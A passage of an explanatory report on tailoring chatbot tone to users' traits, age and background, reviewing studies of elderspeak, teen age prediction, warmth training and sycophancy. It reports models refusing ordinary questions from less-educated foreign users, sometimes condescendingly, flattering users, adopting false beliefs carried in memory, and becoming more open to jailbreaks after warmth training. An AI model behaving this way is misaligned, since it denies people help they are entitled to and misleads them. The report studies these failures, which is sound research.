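This is more than 0.06 only if a is greater than 0.21/0.36, or about 0.58.

| Policy | Average gain | Users who get a tone that harms them | Users who miss a tone that would help |
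|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral for everyone | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Warm for everyone | 0.060 | 30% | 0% |
| Guess, right 54% of the time | 0.044 | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| Guess, right 65% of the time | 0.084 | 10.5% | 24.5% |
| Guess, right 80% of the time | 0.138 | 6% | 14% |
| Guess, always right | 0.210 | 0% | 0% |

Guessing at random isn't good enough because most users benefit from warmth, and random guesses would take it away from many of them. Even when guesses are 65% accurate, more than half of the users switched to the neutral tone would have done better with the warm one. The policy still helps overall because each user harmed by warmth gains more from the switch than each wrongly switched user loses.

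For a trait that half of users have, guessing correctly 58% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. The example splits users 70/30, so the comparison is rough, but the ordinary assistant's correlation of 0.12 is well below 0.26. Guesses based on Facebook updates are just above it, and only chatbots designed to assess personality are comfortably above it.

The real requirement is stricter, because the example assumes that the trait determines which tone is best. Suppose the chatbot guesses the trait correctly 65% of the time, and the trait correctly predicts the best tone for 80% of people. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chatbot picks the right tone with probability 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, which removes nearly all the advantage over using a warm tone with everyone.

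Switching only the users a company is surest about would add little if the harmed 30% are the highest scorers on a trait and the guesses correlate with it at 0.12. In that case, only about 4% of users would be worth switching, and the average gain would rise by less than 0.001.

Average accuracy can also hide who benefits. If the company guessed correctly 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, as on the dashboard, men would gain 0.103 points on average and women 0.061. Women would gain almost exactly as much if the chatbot used a warm tone with everyone.

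Adapting tone using guesses that are right 54% of the time produces a smaller average benefit than using a warm tone with everyone, but it harms less than half as many people. The better choice depends on how much weight the company gives to harm.

### How noisy guesses hide an interaction

Researchers who sort people by a chatbot's guesses have the same problem as those who use an inaccurate questionnaire, but it is worse. If the guesses in the example are right 65% of the time, warmth appears to help the first group by 0.15 points instead of 0.3, and to harm the second by 0.05 instead of 0.5. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, so researchers need about 3,000 users instead of 230 to detect it.

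If the guesses are right less than 58% of the time, warmth appears to help both groups, because so many people labeled "harmed" actually benefit from it. The researchers would see an ordinal interaction and recommend the warm tone for everyone, although it harms 30% of users.

The same thing happens with a continuous score. In standard deviation units, the interaction coefficient shrinks in proportion to the correlation r between the guess and the trait, so the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/r². A study using the covert assessor's guesses would need about five times as many people as one that measured the trait accurately, and a study using the ordinary assistant's guesses would need more than 70 times as many. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by giving people a good questionnaire before the chat, even if the finished product will have to guess.

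## Adjusting tone to a user's age

A change in tone that helps one older person can insult another, and a company that wants a special tone for teenagers first has to work out which users are teenagers. Even so, age looks easier to adapt to than personality, because many users give their date of birth when they sign up and most people already talk differently to children, colleagues and older relatives.

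### When speakers adjust too much

*Communication accommodation theory*, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s, describes how people adjust their speech to each other and how listeners interpret the changes. Speakers often *converge*, for example by picking up the other person's pace, accent or vocabulary. The listener may take this as friendliness or as mockery.

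*Over-accommodation* means adjusting more than the listener needs, often because of a stereotype. A shop assistant might shout at a customer because he has white hair, even though his hearing is perfect. In 1986 Ellen Ryan and colleagues described how this can harm older people. If others talk to them only in simple, babyish language, they get fewer chances for real conversation and may think less of themselves.

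The best-studied example is *elderspeak*, the simplified, sing-song or over-familiar speech that many people use with older adults. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) gives the example of a caregiver who says "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" and cites research that found elderspeak in two out of three nursing-home conversations.

*Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023) lists 11 features of elderspeak that researchers look for, including pet names, "we" instead of "you", exaggerated praise and questions added to the end of a sentence. A chatbot could produce most of these in text.

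### Which parts of elderspeak help

*Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020), a review of 83 articles, reported that studies disagree about whether elderspeak helps older adults understand, partly because researchers define it differently. To settle the question, researchers have to vary the features of elderspeak separately.

In the map task used in *The effects of practicing speech accommodations to older adults* (Kemper, Othick and colleagues, 1998), a listener tries to draw a route from someone's spoken instructions. In 1999, Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden used a similar task to test the parts of elderspeak separately. Older adults did better when the speaker used fewer subordinate clauses and repeated or explained things. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch did not help, and could leave listeners less confident in their ability to communicate.

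A short sentence can still be hard to follow. "Turn left at the shop that the man you met owns" has only 11 words, but it contains two nested clauses. "Walk past the church and the post office and then turn left at the bridge" is longer but easier to follow. This table combines Kemper and Harden's results with other research that García reviews.

| Feature | Effect on understanding | How it comes across |
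|---|---|---|
| Fewer subordinate clauses | Helps | Usually fine in a normal voice |
| Repetition and explanation | Helps | Depends on what accompanies it |
| Shorter sentences, slower speech | Mixed results | Depends on what accompanies it |
| High pitch, exaggerated intonation | No help, and sometimes harm | Often patronising, though some listeners find it supportive |
| Pet names, "we" for "you" | No obvious benefit | Often patronising |

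García argues that the combination of speech features matters more than any single one. Listeners may take simple grammar in a normal voice as help with the task, but the same grammar in a sing-song voice as a judgement of their competence. Several of the studies he cites fit this hypothesis, but he says it still needs testing.

*Words and Language Matter* (2026) recommends avoiding all elderspeak, but its definition covers only inappropriately childish speech. García's definition also includes simpler grammar, and García wants to keep the useful parts, so the two disagree less than it seems.

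### Which older adults benefit

Healthy older adults know more words than younger adults but take longer to process them. García therefore suggests that speakers slow down for older adults rather than choose simpler words. People with Alzheimer's disease also lose vocabulary, so they may need both slower speech and simpler words. People read a chatbot's answers at their own pace, which weakens the case for simplifying text for every older user.

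Mentally sharp people have the most obvious reason to resent elderspeak. KFF Health News' *Honey, Sweetie, Dearie* describes a 92-year-old retired county planner whose aide called him "sweetheart" when offering to help. He replied, "What, are we getting married?" Elderspeak may also affect what other people think of the listener. In Balsis and Carpenter's *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, 188 observers judged conversations and took a negative view of both the person using elderspeak and the person receiving it.

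People with dementia may not be more tolerant of elderspeak. García cites a study in which they were twice as likely to resist care when staff used it. Staff may start using it when someone is already resisting, so this comparison doesn't show which came first. But in a later programme, nursing-home staff learned to replace "we" and sing-song intonation with ordinary adult speech, and afterwards met less resistance and relied less on antipsychotic drugs.

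The best approach may change as dementia progresses. According to García, people in the early stages often still notice condescension, while people in the late stages may need exaggerated intonation and direct prompts to hold their attention. If he is right, this is a disordinal interaction, because the same speech harms one group and helps the other. But the relevant trait is the stage of dementia rather than age, since one 82-year-old can be in an early stage and another in a late one.

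### Older adults and a warm voice assistant

There is much less evidence about how older adults respond to a chatbot's tone. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults illustrated stories about Arthur, an older man living alone, and his voice assistant, Robin. Robin reminded Arthur about a chore or warned him of a danger, then explained why. Each participant heard a warm, blunt, lively or reserved version of Robin.

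The four versions gave the same facts in the same synthetic voice, which the researchers slowed by only 10% because unnaturally slow speech can seem patronising. When the rubbish bin was full, the warm version of Robin said "I thought a reminder while you are nearby might be helpful", and the blunt version said "Take it out now."

Participants rated the warm version more favourably than the blunt one, whether Robin's explanation cited something Arthur had said or a reading from a sensor in his home. Sensor-based explanations did especially well in emergencies, and their advantage was larger when Robin was reserved.

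These results don't show that a chatbot should be warmer with older people. Mathur and colleagues didn't test a younger group, and younger adults might dislike a blunt assistant just as much. They also didn't test a neutral version, so Robin's bluntness may have lowered the ratings more than its warmth raised them. With 35 people per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger in people's average ratings, so it couldn't show whether some older adults preferred the blunt version.

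The participants were also judging how an assistant spoke to somebody else, and living with the assistant themselves could change their minds. Mathur and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shahid and colleagues in which older adults' preferences among assistant personalities differed between short laboratory sessions and longer use at home. Ratings also don't show whether a warm assistant makes people more likely to understand a warning or to notice a false one.

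### How ChatGPT identifies teenagers

ChatGPT changes how it talks to users based on a guess about their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the age the person gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the person talks about. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for minors.

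Since August 2026, users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the system judges to be under 18, have received ChatGPT for Teens. Many of its rules restrict content, limiting graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. Other features, such as break reminders and a study mode that gives hints instead of answers, affect how teenagers use the product.

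A smaller set of rules concerns tone. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT may not use romantic language or terms of endearment with teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that it should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI also wants to avoid over-accommodation. One principle in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) is to respond to teenagers while "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults".

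Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, found that users of a teen account could still choose a friendly style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. They think this may conflict with the rule against emotional dependence, since a warm voice may affect a teenager even if the chatbot never claims to have feelings.

### When the age is wrong

An adult whose account moves into the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the teen settings stay on until they do. They can verify it through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. Once they verify their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who mind the extra step less than having to hand over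 more personal details because a chatbot got their age wrong.

OpenAI admits that its age prediction "is not perfect", but its help page gives no error rate. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million minors.

The share of adults whom the system mistakes for minors matters just as much, because there are far more adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and the system misjudges 5% of the adults (an invented figure). It would correctly identify 88 million minors but also put 45 million adults in the teen version, where they would make up about a third of the users.

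For its risk assessment *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested for the opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult. Its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but did not switch any of the accounts to the teen version. The Institute warns that parents may mistake such replies for a sign that the protections are on.

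Some companies limit access by age instead of changing the tone. As of July 2025, Anthropic required users to be at least 18, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 after lawsuits that alleged links to teenage suicides, according to a presentation by Michael Robb. Companies still need to know the user's age to enforce such limits, but they don't have to decide which tone suits a 14-year-old.

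### Did the tone change?

The Youth AI Safety Institute also asked ChatGPT the same 168 questions about friendship, feelings and growing up before and after the teen version launched. Most answers were functionally identical, and some were nearly word for word the same. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, its reply both times included "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT also still named a favourite colour, deep blue, and added a blue heart.

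Other changes made the answers harder to read. Replies became about half as long, but on a matched set of mental health questions the average reading level rose from roughly eighth to tenth grade. The formula behind these grades uses only syllable counts and sentence length, but the replies also contained more clinical vocabulary. The Institute detected no difference between the answers to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

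OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the launch may not have caused these differences. The testers also didn't change the tone settings, so they didn't measure what happens when a teenager chooses more warmth.

### How adolescents respond to a friend-like chatbot

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, to read two conversations. In both, a chatbot gave supportive advice to a student whose group had ignored their ideas. One chatbot was friend-like and said things like "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". The other, "transparent" chatbot was kind but more informational, and pointed out that AI does not have feelings.

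Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% of adolescents and 53% of parents chose the friend-like chatbot. Only 14% of adolescents chose the transparent one, compared with 29% of parents. The adolescents also rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Friend-like | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
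| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots equally helpful, because the difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). That conclusion is doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. With a sample this size, a simple comparison of the two helpfulness ratings would give a p value of about 0.002 or less, however closely the ratings were correlated. The published p value is probably higher because of how the analysis adjusted for characteristics such as age. Adolescents apparently did find the friend-like chatbot more helpful, although its advice was much the same as the other's.

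Older adolescents trusted the friend-like chatbot slightly less than younger ones did, and boys rated it slightly higher than girls did on all five measures. These correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.16 in size.

Preferences were more clearly related to anxiety and family relationships. On scales where the average young person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10, adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot scored 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. Their parents also rated their family relationships lower, at 46.6 compared with 51.9. The two groups did not differ significantly in depression.

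Kim and colleagues suggest that vulnerable adolescents may be drawn to friend-like chatbots and come to rely on them. But those who preferred the friend-like chatbot had about average anxiety, while the other group, which had only about 35 members, was unusually calm. The adolescents also answered the mood questions after reading the conversations, which might have influenced their answers.

More importantly, someone's preference for a chatbot doesn't show whether it would help or harm them. An anxious 12-year-old who likes the friend-like chatbot might take its advice and talk to her group, or might talk to the chatbot instead. The study can't show which is more likely, because nobody in it used either chatbot.

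The two conversations also differed both in warmth and in whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings. A chatbot can be warm without making such claims, for example by saying "That sounds really frustrating" but not "I care". OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid the claims but allow a warm style. To test these rules, researchers would need a third version in which the chatbot is warm without claiming feelings.

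### What age stands for

Age itself often matters when a company restricts content, because the company may have legal duties to minors, and a mature 15-year-old is still a minor. When a company adjusts tone, though, age is mostly a stand-in for other characteristics, many of which it could ask about or observe more directly.

| What age may stand for | What might help | A better clue than age |
|---|---|---|
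| Poor hearing | A louder, clearer voice, with a transcript | The user's sound settings |
| Slower processing of speech | Pauses and fewer subordinate clauses | Requests to repeat something |
| Little experience with chatbots | Explaining what the chatbot can get wrong | A question when the user signs up |
| Loneliness | Uncertain, since warmth may comfort or encourage dependence | The user's own account |

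Poor hearing is a reason to change how a voice assistant speaks but not how a chatbot writes. Inexperience does not always follow age, since 10% of the adolescents in Kim's study had not used ChatGPT. Loneliness can affect a 13-year-old or an 83-year-old, so a chatbot that was warmer with old users and more reserved with young ones would treat two lonely people in opposite ways.

If 30% of users over 75 had trouble following a voice assistant, simplifying its speech for everyone over 75 would be unnecessary for the other 70% and would miss younger users with the same problem. The assistant could instead offer to slow down or rephrase, which would reach users of any age who have trouble, without needing to know how old they are.

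## How a warmer tone can change the content of an answer

Researchers who test the effect of a chatbot's tone assume that the warm and neutral versions give people the same information. Mathur and colleagues could guarantee this for Robin, their voice assistant, because they wrote its lines in advance. But a language model composes a new answer each time. When researchers at Oxford trained five models to sound warmer, the models also got more facts wrong.

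Aptitude-treatment interactions are harder to identify when a warmer tone also changes the content of an answer. Suppose anxious people do worse with a warm chatbot. They may have responded badly to the warmth, or the chatbot may have given them worse answers because they sounded anxious. In the second case, the company needs to fix the answers, and the tone may be fine.

### The Oxford warmth study

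In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then used the warm answers to *fine-tune* five models, which means continuing their training on a small set of examples. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen 32B, Mistral Small and two sizes of Meta's Llama. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

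Each model answered the same questions before and after this training. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. This is a large increase, since the models were originally wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. But it is well below the "10 to 30" points in the abstract, so that range can't describe the average plain question.

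The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes how two versions of a model answered when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then suggested that declassified American documents supported the escape.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to some questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

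| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. When users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A company that relied on these tests would have missed most of the problem.

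Length did not explain the increase in errors either. The warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But after adjusting for length, warmth training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

In the most informative check, the researchers trained GPT-4o, Qwen 32B and the larger Llama on cold versions of the same answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were always lower than the warm models'. The comparison is less reliable for GPT-4o because its cold training was unstable and required a gentler setting.

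Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructing these three models to be warm. The instructions had smaller and less consistent effects, although Qwen 32B still lost up to 14 points when users stated a false belief. This result matters for products with a tone menu, since a company can change tone through instructions without retraining the model.

The "warm" answers in this study combined more empathy, more words like "we", a more informal style and more validating language. Validation is close to agreement, so a model that learns to tell people their feelings make sense might also learn to tell them their factual claims are correct. Because these features were combined, the study can't show whether a friendly style without validation would have caused as many errors.

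Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, make a stronger objection. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, training one version of each model on warm rewrites of the answers and another on the original answers. The table gives average scores, calculated from the published results, on three kinds of question that the Oxford study also used: misconceptions, trivia and medicine.

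| Model | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Training without any change of tone did about as much damage as training for warmth. Shi and colleagues blame this on the mismatch between rambling, multi-turn conversations and short factual tests.

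The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations, which made the models more likely to lose existing knowledge. The Oxford team tried cold training only on larger models, so their figure for the smaller Llama may well include damage that retraining would cause whatever the tone. For the three larger models, cold training on the same conversations did little harm, so warmth remains the best explanation for the damage from warm training.

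Shi and colleagues also tested the Oxford instructions for warmth as a prompt. The prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. It halved Llama's score for medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason. A company therefore can't assume that a warm prompt will affect a new model the way it affected the last one.

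### Who gets the extra errors

The Oxford figures imply that switching everyone from the original model to the warm one would add about 74 errors per 1,000 plain questions and 119 per 1,000 questions from people who say they are sad.

Sadness in a message is not quite an aptitude, because it may last only an hour and because the researchers added it to the questions, with no real users taking part. But people high in neuroticism probably mention sadness more often. If so, they would get more wrong answers than other users over a year with the same chatbot.

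A chatbot that became warmer only when users seemed distressed could concentrate the errors caused by warmth on those users. This is an inference, because the Oxford study did not test an adaptive system. If 10% of questions came from such users and the system always recognised them, any errors caused by the warmer tone would fall entirely within that 10%.

| Policy | Extra errors, sad users | Extra errors, other users | Average |
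|---|---|---|---|
| Original tone for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm for everyone | 11.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Warm only for sad users | 11.9 | 0 | 1.2 |

Compared with warmth for everyone, the adaptive policy cuts the average increase in errors from 7.9 points to 1.2, but sad users are no better off and now get all of the extra errors. The actual increase would probably be smaller if the system adapted through a prompt. Some sad users want company more than facts, but someone who is miserable about a diagnosis may also be asking which drugs are safe to combine.

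A user's distress can affect a chatbot's answers even without warmth training. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. The ordinary Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis services instead of answering. But models became more honest on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

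### When the answer depends on who is asking

A user's background can change the answer too. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each multiple-choice question. In one experiment, they changed the person's education and country but kept the hobbies and other details the same. This table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

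| User's biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| American, more educated | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| American, less educated | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95% | 69% | 66% |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so the distraction of having any biography in the prompt may explain much of its decline. In other experiments, all three models were less accurate on common misconceptions when the biography described a less educated user or contained non-native English.

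Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell one of them when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested talking about fishing instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

Claude also imitated the users' English. It told a Russian villager that a bar graph is an "Easy way to compare numbers, da?", which is crude over-accommodation. The answer was right, but the example shows how a model can change both its tone and its willingness to help in response to the same cue.

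The biographies were close to caricature, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Later studies with less artificial evidence have mixed results. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 versions of real writing requests, varying the fluency of the English, and gave them to 34 openly available models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and style of argument, though not their spelling mistakes, so someone who asks for help because their English is weak may get weaker English back.

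Differences between demographic groups look much smaller when users don't state who they are. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from people in many countries, added a question about salary, benefits, health, law or politics, and tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and the newer Qwen 3.6. Even where groups differed significantly, the average gap in recommended salary between the most distinct groups was only about $360. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000, and the topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did. The study measured differences in advice, not accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the findings about fluency.

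A chatbot's answer can also depend on how it learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of conveying a user's background and reports that models did not seem to link an identity implied by a name or past conversations with the same identity stated outright. A test that begins "I am a senior citizen" may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot treats older people who never mention their age.

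### What memory adds

Chatbots with memory can carry a user's beliefs into later conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They gave five models these profiles along with ten stories about personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum. Forum members had judged the narrator of each story to be in the wrong, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the narrator was at fault.

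| Model | Sycophantic answers without a profile | Change with a profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant |

For the first three models, the full conversations had effects of 2 to 12 points, much smaller than those of the profiles. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the profile's contents. They found no significant differences by gender or politics, but 38 students are too few to rule them out.

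GPT-5.1 did well in that study, but a different test revealed a weakness in its successor, GPT-5.2. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief in one conversation and asked a related question in another. They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 18% to 41% of the time when it had only notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on moral questions rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with one of the systems.

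The notes often left out the chatbot's side of the conversation. Suppose a user says it is fine to read a partner's messages and the chatbot disagrees. A memory system may save only "User thinks it is fine to read a partner's messages", and the next conversation starts from that note. Saving the chatbot's replies as well, or a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced the problem.

Memory can also improve answers. When the simulated user had been right and the model wrong, stored beliefs about moral questions led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time. The same feature can therefore improve answers for people with correct beliefs and worsen them for people with incorrect ones, a reversal called a disordinal interaction. People with incorrect beliefs are also less likely to notice the effect, particularly if people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them.

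False memories can also make a chatbot's factual answers less accurate. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a memory that pointed to the wrong answer cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56.1% to 40.2%.

### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer makes it less accurate. Their five models date from 2024, and large companies may train for warmth in more sophisticated ways. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

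In a similar experiment, described in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote the users in the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the training examples would show warmth without easy agreement. They were concerned about *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into producing harmful content, and found that ordinary warmth training made models more vulnerable to them. The Oxford team, by contrast, had found no change in refusals of harmful requests.

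Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can become warmer without agreeing with the user more. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of users that included Big Five traits. With these descriptions, the models generally offered more emotional validation. They also became more willing to challenge how the user saw the problem when giving personal advice, but they gave way more easily in debates. On factual questions, the descriptions had no systematic effect on sycophancy.

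Shi and colleagues came closest to separating warmth from accuracy through training. They fine-tuned their three small models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, all with warm answers. Scores on misconceptions, trivia and medicine fell by no more than 3 points, but all three models became less honest under pressure, and Llama's honesty score dropped from 50% to 27%. Another version used a direct tone for mathematics, a professional one for medicine, a firm one for correcting users and a warm one for emotional support. It was more honest than the uniformly warm version in all three models, though usually less empathetic. This supports fitting the tone to the task, as do the advertising experiments by Xu and colleagues.

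The problem persists in the newest models. *FIGS* (2026) covers eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them more likely to withhold validation that users deserved. In a smaller test of four models, two still showed this side effect when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

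A company could instead settle the content of an answer before adjusting its tone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, found that Llama 3.3's accuracy varied by up to 3.8 points with the identity a user stated, although the difference between true and false answers was about equally detectable in the model's internal numbers for every identity. Their system removes irrelevant personal details from the question, writes an answer, and then adjusts the style. If the restyled answer no longer means the same thing, the user gets the plain one. This reduced the differences between users by 77% on average, but they measured that before the restyling step, so the final change of tone still needs its own test.

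## Whether people like and trust a chatbot that resembles them

Tone can affect how much people like and trust an answer even when the content stays the same. Experiments with language models give little support to the popular idea that people prefer a chatbot with a personality like their own. They provide much stronger evidence that people prefer one that shares their opinions, but opinions are part of an answer's content, not its tone.

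### Similar or complementary

The *similarity-attraction hypothesis* holds that people are drawn to others who resemble them in attitudes, values or personality. The psychologist Donn Byrne developed it in the 1960s, beginning with shared attitudes. Later meta-analyses by Matthew Montoya and colleagues linked attraction to *perceived* similarity, or how alike two people feel they are. This can differ from *actual* similarity, such as close scores on a questionnaire, because two introverts may never notice what they have in common.

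Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested the hypothesis with computers. In 1996, Youngme Moon and Nass gave people computers with pre-written replies that were either dominant or submissive, and people preferred the computer that resembled them. Nass and Kwan Min Lee later found that extraverts preferred an extraverted synthetic voice. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports that the effect was weaker in text.

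People might instead prefer a partner who complements them, as a talkative person may enjoy a good listener. In a 2000 study by Katherine Isbister and Nass, people tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality differed from their own. Other researchers have found no effect. Spagnolli and colleagues, for example, saw no significant benefit from matching a health assistant's Big Five profile to the user's.

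Most people may like the same chatbot, whether or not it resembles them. Sarah Völkel and Lale Kaya found that agreeable users especially liked an agreeable chatbot, but that most users disliked a disagreeable one, however agreeable they were themselves.

### Separating a match from a popular style

A version of the interaction formula keeps these possibilities apart. Let A be the user's trait and B the chatbot's style, each +1 for extraverted and -1 for introverted. Then

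rating = c + pA + gB + sAB.

Only two terms affect the comparison between chatbots. The term g is people's general liking for the extraverted style, and the interaction term s is positive if people prefer a chatbot similar to themselves and negative if they prefer a complementary one.

Switching from the introverted chatbot to the extraverted one changes an extravert's rating by 2(g + s) and an introvert's by 2(g - s). The two groups prefer different chatbots (a disordinal interaction) only if s is larger than g in absolute value. If g is larger, both groups prefer the same chatbot, even though matching affects their ratings.

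In a study of job advice, Fernau, Hillmann and colleagues (2022, *Towards Personality-Aware Chatbots*) analysed answers from 266 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. A 12-question test, similar to Myers-Briggs, classed each person as an introvert or extravert and as a "thinking" or "feeling" type. Each person then discussed jobs with two scripted chatbots in random order, one written for their own type and one for the opposite type. The extraverted chatbot, Carla, was informal and used plenty of emojis, while the introverted one, Sophia, was formal and wrote longer sentences.

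On scales from 1 to 5, people were more satisfied with the chatbot that matched them (3.94 against 3.58), found it more appropriate (3.74 against 3.24) and trusted it slightly more (3.52 against 3.38). Fernau and colleagues concluded that matching has a small positive effect. But 62% of the participants were introverts, so the matching chatbot was usually Sophia, the introverted one, and people generally preferred Sophia.

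The published averages are enough to work out what each group preferred. Let x be Sophia's lead over Carla among introverts, and y her lead among extraverts. For trust, her overall lead was 0.46 and the matching chatbot's lead was 0.14, so

0.62x + 0.38y = 0.46

0.62x - 0.38y = 0.14.

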